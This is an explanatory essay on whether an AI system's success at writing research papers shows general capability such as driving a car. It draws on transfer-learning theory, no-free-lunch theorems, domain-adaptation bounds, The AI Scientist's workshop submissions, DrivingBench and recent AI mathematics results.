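# Does skill at writing scientific papers carry over to driving? What success on one kind of task shows about an AI system's general capability

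## Four meanings of the question, and how the two tasks differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do much of the work of a research scientist. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea, writes the code to test it, runs the experiments and writes a paper on the results. The researchers sent three of its papers to a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a major machine-learning conference, and the reviewers scored one of them above the average threshold for acceptance. Few people could write such a paper without years of training, whereas most adults can learn to drive.

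Those two facts naturally lead people to expect that a system able to do the harder task can also do the easier one, or soon will. Driving is a useful test of that expectation because it has so little in common with writing papers, and researchers have begun to study it directly. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) connected four general-purpose AI models to the steering and speed controls of a Toyota Corolla in a parking lot. The self-driving taxis already on the roads don't answer the question, because companies built them for driving and they don't write papers.

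### Where the question comes from

For most of the history of AI, skill at one task did not carry over to another. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the best Go players in 2016, could only play Go. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the example of a self-driving car, which can't submit a valid chess move even when a chessboard is held up to its camera, while the best chess program can't find its way to city hall. Designers gave each program the data and structure for a single domain, so it had nothing it could use in a second one.

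People have taken success on one task as progress toward general intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives several examples. Admirers called Deep Blue the first step in a revolution, IBM promoted its later system Watson in much the same words, and others praised the language model GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that all work on machine intelligence lies along one line leading to general intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress toward it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

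A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion, and some early successes really are first steps toward a larger goal. Dreyfus argues that nobody can tell this from the success alone. Someone has to show separately that more progress of the same kind would lead from the first achievement to the second.

Driving is not necessarily easier than writing papers for a machine, because tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that it is fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving rely on abilities that evolved over roughly a billion years and work so well that people don't notice the effort. Abstract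 thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and feels hard mainly because humans are new at it. On this view, it is unsurprising that a machine could write papers but be unable to drive.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has ever tested it and that its examples come from a biased sample. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither sort interesting, and leaving them out more or less guarantees a negative correlation between how hard the remaining tasks are for humans and how hard they are for machines. He also offers computer vision as a counterexample. It was once a standard illustration of the paradox, but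 object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013.

The sampling objection seems right, and driving doesn't fit Moravec's paradox well. Waymo started testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, long before any program could write a passable paper. But a much weaker claim is enough to block the inference from papers to driving. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, says that a task's difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI. Machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Nobody has measured this correlation over a fair sample of tasks either, so "weak" is a judgement. But if it is even roughly correct, the fact that people find writing papers harder than driving tells us little about which is harder for machines.

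A change in how developers build AI systems reopened the question. Most current systems are neural networks, which are programs containing a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Developers used to train one network for translation and another for answering questions. Then they began to train single, very large networks to predict the next word in vast and varied collections of text. GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. These networks turned out to handle many language tasks, including some that nobody had specifically trained them for.

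The Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Many now accept images as well as text, which makes them vision-language models. Developers can adapt a foundation model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. According to *Foundation models in brief* (2022), a limited amount of labelled data can be enough. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts without example answers to copy, a rule scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of output more likely. Researchers compare the resulting systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

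So the answer from the chess era no longer holds by default. Deep Blue could not process a picture of a road, whereas a current foundation model may well accept one and output a steering command. We would still have to test whether the command is any good.

### Four claims

Someone who says that success at research shows an AI system could drive may mean any of these:

1. One system can do both tasks. The model that writes papers can also drive the car.
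2. Training on one task improves the other. Make a model better at research and it becomes a better driver.
3. Scores on one task predict scores on the other. Across many systems, the good researchers tend to be the good drivers.
4. A system that is good at research could build a driver. It would write or train the software that drives, and need never touch the wheel.

Each can be true while the others are false. A company could put a paper-writing model and a separate driving program in one box, with a switch that sends each request to the right one. The box would do both jobs, but more practice at writing papers would not improve its driving. If other companies' paper-writing models came without a driving program, their research scores would not predict driving ability. And if a model's papers were all about medieval charters, it might be useless at engineering.

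Suppose that training on papers takes a model from 2 percent of the way round a driving course to 4 percent, perhaps because it now follows written instructions more closely. The training helped, but the model still can't drive or build anything that can. Its research score may also be a poor predictor of how its driving ranks against other models', if differences in driving ability come mostly from how much driving video each developer used.

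Prediction can also hold when the other three do not. If rich developers buy more of every kind of training data, their models could lead on both tasks even though the best driver among them gets only a tenth of the way round, practice at writing papers never changes any model's driving, and none of the models can write control software. A model that takes in only text might also design a simulator, train a separate network inside it and deliver a working driver. If that text-only model had to drive the car directly, it would score zero however much it trained on papers, and so would every other text-only model.

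There is a case much like that last one in robotics. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which language models were given a simulated four-legged robot to balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote strong control programs for it, but both lagged far behind when they had to set the motor forces themselves.

The evidence for one system doing both jobs is more roundabout than it looks. In DrivingBench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the Corolla to the end of a 127-metre course of cones on its second attempt. But The AI Scientist ran on other models, among them OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so the paper and the drive came from different systems. Astra could very probably write a workshop paper as well, since Lu and colleagues found that the quality of the papers rises with the release date of the underlying model.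 (The same trend is a warning about prediction: any two skills that improve with each generation of models will have correlated scores, whether or not training on one does anything for the other.)

The claims also require different evidence. A driving test can show whether a system that writes papers can also drive. Testing whether training in paper writing carries over to driving requires comparing two copies of a model that differ only in that training. Testing whether skill at one task predicts skill at the other requires scores from many systems on both. Testing whether a system can build a driver requires giving it a computer and measuring how well the driving system it builds performs.

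### What transfer is and how to measure it

Researchers call the carry-over from training *transfer*. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, explain that experience gained in learning one task can help with a related but different one. Transfer is measured as the difference between a model's score on task B after training on task A and the same model's score without that training. It is positive if the training raises the score and negative if it lowers it. Far transfer is transfer between tasks that share little in content, inputs or actions, so any transfer from writing papers to driving would be far transfer. People routinely reuse what they have learned in new settings, but in 2021 Mitchell described getting machines to do so as still an open problem.

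The words "same model" matter because, if we compare one company's mathematics model with another company's ordinary chatbot, the difference in their scores reflects everything the two companies did differently.

Suppose training lifts a model's score on task A from 40 to 60, and its score on task B, which it did not practise, goes from 30 to 32. A gain of 20 points on A came with a gain of 2 points on B, so a tenth of the gain carried over. That is the simplest way to put it, and there are others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use relative gains, dividing each improvement by the score the model started from. Their "Transferability Index" is the average relative gain on the other tasks divided by the average relative gain on mathematics, times 100. On the numbers above:

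- relative gain on A: (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.50
- relative gain on B: (32 − 30) / 30 ≈ 0.067
- index: 0.067 / 0.50 × 100 ≈ 13 percent

The index comes out above a tenth because B started lower, which makes each point on B a larger share of the starting score. The choice hardly matters with these numbers, but it can matter a lot. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned one version of a model called Qwen3-14B on worked mathematics solutions, and its average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.7 to 32.3. Its index for other kinds of reasoning was 741.5 percent. Nearly all of that came from a single planning benchmark, on which the model went from 10.7 to 69.3. The index divides by a small gain and averages in a huge one, so its size means little. The researchers mainly check whether it is above zero, which is sensible, but here it was positive even though the model got worse on two of the group's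 four benchmarks.

A ratio of gains also leaves out the level reached. If passing the driving test takes a score of 90, a system that scores 32 fails, no matter how much of that score came from task A.

Reinforcement learning researchers often ask a slightly different question: whether earlier training helps a system that will also train on the new task. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes three measures of this. Jumpstart is the improvement in the system's first score on the new task. Time to threshold is how much sooner the system reaches a required standard. Asymptotic performance is how well it performs once further practice stops helping. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) turns this last measure into a "transfer ratio", final performance with transfer divided by final performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.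 The measures can give different results. For example, a model trained to write papers might at first steer as badly as any other but need half as many hours of driving data to become competent.

A developer that already has a research model has already paid for its training, so any head start at driving is free. A developer that only wants a driving system has to count the time spent training on papers, and a small head start would probably not be worth it.

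### The two tasks side by side

How much skill can carry over depends on what the two tasks have in common. The table compares machine-learning research, as The AI Scientist does it, with driving. The driving figures come from DrivingBench, in which a general-purpose model drove.

| | Writing a research paper | Driving a car |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text, code, experimental results, some plots | A changing camera view, plus speed and steering angle |
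| Outputs | Text and code | Steering and speed |
| Decisions per second | No required rate | Steady correction while moving; the models took 4.9 to 22.2 seconds (medians) to send a command |
| Delay before feedback | Seconds for a coding error, up to one or two hours for an experiment, weeks or more for reviewers | Almost none: the view changes as the car moves |
| Chance to retry | Frequent; one version allows up to four repairs per experiment | None within a drive |
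| Cost of one error | Usually a wasted run or a rejected paper | Anything from a flattened cone to a death |
| Test of success | Reviewers score the finished paper | The car arrives without leaving its lane or hitting anything |
| Share of the skill in writing | Most of it: papers, code, textbooks | The rules of the road, and little of the handling |

The most obvious difference is time. A model can spend a minute on its next line of code without the experiment changing in the meantime. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so it would travel nearly 70 metres during a pause of 4.9 seconds, the shortest median in the table. Ramabadran and colleagues found that even at parking-lot speeds, the Corolla typically moved about 4 metres between the camera taking Astra's latest picture and the car accepting Astra's command. Legged robots allow far less delay, because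 they can fall over while the model is thinking. Berman and colleagues put the requirement for controlling one in real time at roughly 83 commands a second, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for current models.

Retrying probably matters as much as speed. When an experiment crashes, The AI Scientist reads the error message, patches the code and runs it again. The more open-ended version explores many branches of an experiment and builds on the best one. For the workshop, the human researchers also picked out the most promising ideas and papers, so the paper that reached the reviewers had been selected over others. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will get through ten steps in a row only about 35 percent of the time if it can't retry. With three independent tries at each step and a reliable check on the result, it fails a given step once in a thousand and gets through all ten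 about 99 percent of the time.

The standards of success differ in a similar way. The successful workshop paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6 from its three reviewers, and reviewers can forgive a weak section if the rest is good. In driving, one bad second can make the whole drive a failure. Around a million people a year die in road accidents worldwide, according to AI as Normal Technology. Because of this danger, the DrivingBench researchers kept a human in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake, and that driver ended all ten of the failed attempts.

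The last row of the table bears most directly on what a model could have learned from text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that text lacks nearly all of the relevant knowledge. In a passage that *On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that about 10^15 bytes have reached the child's visual cortex in that time. He concludes that people learn most of what they know through the senses and comparatively little through language. Bytes are a crude measure, because much of what the child sees is almost identical from one moment to the next, while a sentence in a driving manual may condense years of other people's experience. Vision-language models have also trained on images, though probably not on much driving. But LeCun is surely right that reading about steering leaves a good deal out, and DrivingBench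 provides a small demonstration. After each failed attempt, the researchers asked the model what had gone wrong. Two of the four models gave largely accurate written diagnoses but then drove no better.

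## What learning theory says about transfer between tasks

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what a learning program can achieve under stated assumptions. People sometimes read one family of its theorems as proof that no system can be good at everything. Other theorems guarantee that practice on some tasks helps with new ones. Neither kind settles whether skill at writing papers carries over to driving, but together they show what would have to be true for it to do so.

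### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that search for the best of many options, such as the shortest route through a set of cities. They proved that any two such programs do equally well on average over all possible problems. A program that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse on the rest. They told readers to be very wary of generalizing from a few sample problems to others.

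Wolpert had already proved similar results for programs that learn from examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. Every morning for three days, you predict whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories. If you always predict "tasty", you make no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last, so on average you are wrong half the time. A cleverer rule, such as predicting that today will be like yesterday, does well in different histories but produces the same counts, because whatever you predict for the next day, you are wrong in half of the histories that are still possible.

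If every possible problem were equally likely, success at writing papers would be no reason to expect success at driving. But that assumption is very strange, because it implies that even after a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row, the next one would have only a fifty-fifty chance of being tasty. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that learning is impossible in such a world, so it hardly matters that all learners are equally good there.

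The real world has much more structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given set of data. A very short program can output the first million even numbers, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself. At most about one random sequence in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Most of the real datasets they tested could be compressed a great deal.

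They also took tables of non-visual data, such as records of airline delays, rearranged them into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks learned well enough for the researchers to prove useful limits on their error on new cases. So one design can suit very different kinds of data. That supports the idea that one kind of system could learn both to write papers and to drive, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because learning about airline delays didn't have to help a network with anything else.

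In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) argues that a program's success depends on how well it fits the problems it is given. He says he never meant to claim that all problems are equally likely. Some are more likely than others in the real world, but he argues that this alone does not favour any particular program, because the same program would do badly in other worlds with a different uneven mix of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has given no good reason to weigh all those worlds equally either. They conclude only that for every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it fails and another learner succeeds. Any such learner has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others, and it does well where that bias fits.

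People have such biases too. The AI researcher François Chollet notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

No theorem rules out one system being good at both writing papers and driving. But good papers only show that a system's inductive bias suits writing papers. Whether that bias also suits driving depends on what the two tasks have in common.

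### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, found a way to put numbers on what two tasks have in common. They consider a classifier, a program that gives a yes-or-no answer about each input. A spam filter is one example. It trains on a source domain, such as the email of existing users, and then has to work on a target domain, such as the email of a new user. Apart from a small allowance for limited samples, their result is:

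target error ≤ source error + distance + joint error

- Source error is the share of source inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
- Distance is how different the two sets of inputs are, as far as this type of classifier is concerned. Take any two classifiers of the type and find how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs. The distance is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair.
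- Joint error belongs to the single classifier that does best on both domains together. It is that classifier's source error plus its target error.

To prove the bound, let J be the best joint classifier. Our classifier can be wrong on a target input only if J is also wrong or the two disagree, so its target error is at most J's target error plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus the distance. The two can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

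Suppose a spam filter gets 5 percent of the existing users' messages wrong. The distance between their mail and a new user's mail is 0.10, and the best joint filter gets 1 percent wrong on the old mail and 3 percent on the new, for a total of 4. The first filter's error on the new mail is then at most 5 + 10 + 4 = 19 percent. With a distance of 0.50, the limit would be 59 percent, which is useless because tossing a coin gets only 50 percent wrong.

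Real distances can be that large. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones, with clothing reviews as the target. When the source was book or DVD reviews, their estimate of the distance alone was well above one half. The bound still had roughly the same shape as the measured error, and classifiers trained on more distant sources made more mistakes. A large distance is therefore a warning, but transfer may still work. A large joint error is more serious because it means no classifier of that type does well on both domains, so there is no hope of finding a good one for the target by training on the source alone.

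The theory also implies that source data can stop being useful. With values close to those in the review experiments, the best policy under the bound is to ignore the source data once there are about 3,130 labelled examples from the target, even with unlimited source data. That figure applies to simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words, so it can't be used to estimate how much driving data a large network would need. But the same reasoning suggests that a developer with plenty of driving data might gain nothing by adding scientific papers to its training data.

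### Why the bound does not cover papers and driving

The bound applies to one yes-or-no classifier used on two sets of inputs of the same kind. Writing papers and driving have different kinds of input, neither has a yes-or-no output, and no single rule is correct for both.

Stretching the definitions to cover both writing papers and driving doesn't help much. Suppose we count every text and every camera image as a possible input and reduce each job to yes-or-no decisions. If the classifiers are flexible enough, two of them could agree on every text and disagree on every camera image. They would then disagree on 0 percent of inputs for papers and 100 percent for driving, which makes the distance 1. The bound on the target error is then at least 100 percent, which is true of any error rate and so gives no information about driving.

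To get further, we have to assume a shared representation, meaning that the system turns both kinds of input into the same kind of internal description, usually a list of numbers, before it decides anything. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, presented an earlier version of the theory centered on this idea. Developers can also train a network to produce similar internal descriptions for the two domains while keeping its error on the source domain low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) examines this approach.

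Making the inputs from the two tasks look alike is not enough, though. A network that turned every input into the same list of numbers would reduce the distance between them to zero, but it would also discard everything a driver needs to know about the road. The 2019 paper includes a proof that the joint error has a lower limit for any method of this kind. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), later bounds still include a term for the difference between the domains.

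A shared representation is a realistic assumption for a vision-language model, which processes text and images in one network. It is much less clear that the features the model uses to write a good paper would help it stay in a lane.

### Learning from many tasks

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, first published in 2000, asks whether a learner can acquire a useful bias by practising many tasks. Recognizing a handwritten A and recognizing a handwritten B are separate tasks, but both get easier once a learner has discovered that tilting a letter slightly doesn't change which letter it is. In an earlier experiment, Baxter and Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 new ones.

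For neural networks that learn a set of features to share between tasks, Baxter proved that the number of examples needed per task grows roughly as

a + b/n

where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and b reflects how complex the possible sets of features are. Leave out constant factors and suppose that a is 100 and b is 10,000. A learner with a single task needs 10,100 examples. With 100 tasks it needs only 200 for each, and with 1,000 tasks 110. The number never falls below 100, because every task has something of its own to learn. For the features to work on new tasks as well, the learner needs enough practice tasks, and the number that Baxter's proof calls for also grows with b.

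The guarantee applies only when all the tasks have the same kinds of input and output, and when both the practice tasks and the new ones are drawn at random from the same pool, which Baxter calls an environment. Even then, it covers only the average error on new tasks. If that average is 5 percent, as many as one new task in ten could have an error of 50 percent or more. Driving could easily be one of those tasks, and it isn't a random draw, because we chose it for being so unlike writing papers.

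Baxter also warns that a bias learned from a single task is likely to be specific to that task. This counts against the idea that practice at writing papers builds general ability. Foundation models have trained on a huge variety of material, which is closer to what Baxter had in mind. If one of them learned to drive quickly, that variety would explain it more naturally than practice at writing papers, and would probably help explain the model's skill at writing papers too.

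### Skill, learning and breadth

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new things. He argues that skill is a poor measure of it because developers can produce skill by building in their own knowledge of the task or by adding training data. His example is a program that stores a huge number of situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game without being able to do anything else.

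We can infer a person's general ability from their skill at a task because we know how people acquire skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn other things. A machine may have become skilled without such an ability. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

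Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the new tasks differ from what it has seen. If two models start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard of driving, one after 20 hours of practice and the other after 20,000, they are equally good drivers, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

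Research papers are better evidence of intelligence than chess, because research is supposed to find something new, and a proof of an open problem can't have been in the training data. But a model can do new work in a field after training on an enormous amount of earlier work in it. On Chollet's scale of generalization, driving anywhere in the real world is an example of "broad" generalization, which means coping with unforeseen situations within one area of activity. Going from papers to driving would take "extreme" generalization, to tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The distinction still holds, though Chollet's 2019 view that neural networks had achieved neither is now old.

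*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet's test of learning efficiency, ARC, consists of abstract visual puzzles, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical concern that such a test may measure a knack for that type of puzzle. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when we care only about the task. A passenger, for example, wants to know whether the car will arrive safely, not how many hours it took to learn to drive.

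In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping the concept of intelligence from AI evaluation. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, weighted by how likely each task is to come up. A model can be general in this sense without any single inner quality that explains its scores. If its scores on different tasks rise together, that may be because the tasks make overlapping demands. They also found that models with better ARC scores did not necessarily have better ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer.

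This definition is easier to apply than Chollet's, but the result depends heavily on the weight given to each task. A model that scores 90 on papers and 10 on driving has a generality of 50 if the two count equally, and 89.2 if papers make up 99 percent of the work. A reader couldn't tell from either average that the model can't drive. Dhar and colleagues recognize this problem and propose also measuring how success declines as tasks get harder. That requires placing papers and driving on the same scale of difficulty, and how hard people find a task is a doubtful basis for such a scale.

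Their mathematics shows that there are two sources of error when we use test scores to estimate a model's performance on the whole range of tasks. One shrinks as we add questions to each task, and the other shrinks only as we add tasks. Their final formula leaves out the second, and nothing in the derivation justifies that. With a thousand more papers from The AI Scientist, we could measure more precisely how well it writes papers, but we would learn nothing more about how well it drives.

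### What only experiments can settle

Ben-David and colleagues estimated the distance between two domains without knowing any correct answers, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the further apart the domains are. A practical limit of their theory is that this method can't estimate the joint error, which depends on the correct answers in the target domain. Anyone who had enough of those answers wouldn't need transfer. For product reviews they treated the joint error as negligible, which was reasonable because words of praise mean much the same for a book as for a frying pan.

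We have no comparable reason to think that the same features are useful for both writing papers and driving. Finding out would require comparing how well two copies of a model drive when they differ only in their research training.

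## What AI-written papers show about the systems that wrote them

The AI Scientist is a program that passes work between several foundation models in a fixed order. We can't tell what its successful workshop paper is evidence of without separating what the models did from what the program and the human researchers did.

### How The AI Scientist makes a paper

Lu and colleagues built two versions. One starts from code that people wrote for a particular topic. The other, which wrote the workshop papers, starts from little more than a broad theme. It drafts research proposals about as long as a paper's abstract, searches databases of published work and drops any that are too similar to an existing paper.

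It then runs experiments in a branching tree, where each node is one attempt with a plan, a script and the results. In the standard set-up, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the plan and the script, and the program runs the script. If the script crashes, the program marks the node as buggy. If the script finishes, a vision-language model checks the plots, and the program also marks the node as buggy if that model finds a fault such as an unclear label. The program extends several nodes at a time. Sometimes it picks a buggy node to repair, and otherwise GPT-4o chooses the most promising working node to improve.

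The tree grows in four stages. The first gets a basic version working, the second tunes its settings, the third runs the main experiments, and the fourth tests what each part of the method contributes by removing or changing it. After each stage, a model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from there. A language model then fills in a blank conference template, using the notes and plots from the experiments, and looks for papers to cite. Finally, an "Automated Reviewer" reads the paper and accepts or rejects it. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15.

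### The workshop test

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was part of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and invited papers on the limits of current methods, including ideas that hadn't worked. Its reviewers assessed 43 papers, three of them from The AI Scientist. They knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. The paper that scored 6, 7 and 6 reported a negative result. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned from the start. The other two papers scored below the acceptance threshold.

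That bar was fairly low. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. If you sent in three typical papers with independent chances of acceptance, at least one would get in 97 percent of the time, and on average about two would. One acceptance out of three is therefore no better than ordinary submissions would do. Lu and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

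The researchers filtered the system's output at each stage, and so did a part of the job that reviewers can't see. One of their criteria for the final three papers was that the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. This would catch one of the system's common faults, which is implementing the main idea incorrectly. Lu and colleagues correctly point out that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at a higher total cost. Nobody edited the papers, either. But a scientist also has to know which of their own results to trust, and here people made that judgement.

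### A reviewer that makes the opposite mistakes

The Automated Reviewer is OpenAI's o4-mini with instructions based on a conference's guidelines for reviewers. It writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into one decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's actual decisions, mainly using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing scores about 50 percent. The Automated Reviewer scored 69 percent on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which may have been in its training data, and 66 percent on papers from 2025, which were too recent to have been in it.

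The human figure is also 66 percent. It comes from NeurIPS, another leading conference, which sent about a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees. The second committee agreed with 83 percent of the first one's rejections but only 48 percent of its acceptances. The Automated Reviewer showed the reverse pattern on the 2025 papers, agreeing with 83 percent of acceptances but only 48 percent of rejections, so it accepted about half of the papers that the conference had turned down.

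The finding that newer models write better papers rests on the Automated Reviewer's scores. Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models released from 2023 to 2025. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and papers from the latest models came close to the borderline for a workshop. A reviewer that scores too generously can still rank papers correctly, so the trend is probably real. But some of it may only reflect newer models writing in a way that other language models score highly. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which language models gave a set of AI-written papers 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.8.

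### Is the success due to the pipeline or the model?

The pipeline can only write machine-learning papers. Its prompts, stages and stopping rules are all designed for computer experiments, and it has no way to output a steering command. The models inside it are general, and people also use them to write emails and plan holidays. So the workshop paper is evidence of general ability only to the extent that it is due to the models rather than the pipeline.

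When Lu and colleagues changed the model and kept the pipeline, the scores went up, so the model clearly matters. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) compared six research systems on the same eight problems, taken from prize-winning papers at a 2025 conference. One system was the version of The AI Scientist that had passed the workshop test, now running on GPT-4o and two smaller models. An automated review process accepted none of its papers, so the pipeline evidently doesn't guarantee success by itself.

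Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that the design of the pipeline matters more than the amount of computing. Human reviewers rated the cheapest system higher than the most resource-intensive one, which took in 38 times as much text. However, the systems ran on different models, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the pipeline.

A result from May 2026 is easier to interpret because the credit can't go to a paper-writing pipeline. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number can grow only slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1 + δ, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, which means that doubling the number of points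 multiplies the pairs by about 2.02. According to OpenAI (2026), the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics or placed inside a program that searches through proof strategies.

Other results depended on a large system built around the model. To work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars. The result is still evidence of what the model can do, given a huge number of attempts.

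### Proofs that matter to mathematicians

The workshop paper was a modest contribution, but some of the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 is among the most important in decades. On October 18 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. People had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the model used a new auxiliary equation as the key step in proving the conjecture in every dimension. The result also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026). A day later OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step of a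 proof follows from the ones before.

On December 2 Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear transformation is a rule for moving every point of a space, such as a rotation or a stretch. If the space has finitely many dimensions and uses complex numbers, there is always a line through the origin that the rule maps into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar always holds in a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting that matters most in mathematical physics. The paper shows that it doesn't, by constructing a rule that maps no closed subspace into itself except the origin and the whole space.

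The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), describes how this came about. On November 5, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier version of the problem. Both build the rule out of blocks, but OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart, while Claude's links copies of the same block through small disturbances. An internal research model had the proof by November 14, and Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it and worked with Claude on the wording. The work proceeded much as it does among mathematicians, who also build on recent papers by their rivals.

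At least one of these results came from a model already on sale to the public. In July a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in more than two dimensions. Like most counterexamples, it is much easier to check than to find. The formula fits in a single social media post, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*.

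### Experiments are going less well

No tool like Lean can confirm that a computer simulation is right, and AI systems score much lower on this kind of work. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 93 published papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. For each paper, an agent had to rebuild a key experiment in the software that specialists use and submit a program that regenerated the evidence from scratch. The best of the ten systems was GPT-6 Astra, the model that got the Corolla to the end of its course. It earned 59 percent of the available credit on average, but it passed 90 percent, the standard for a full reproduction, on only 13 papers. For 71 of the papers, no system achieved a full reproduction.

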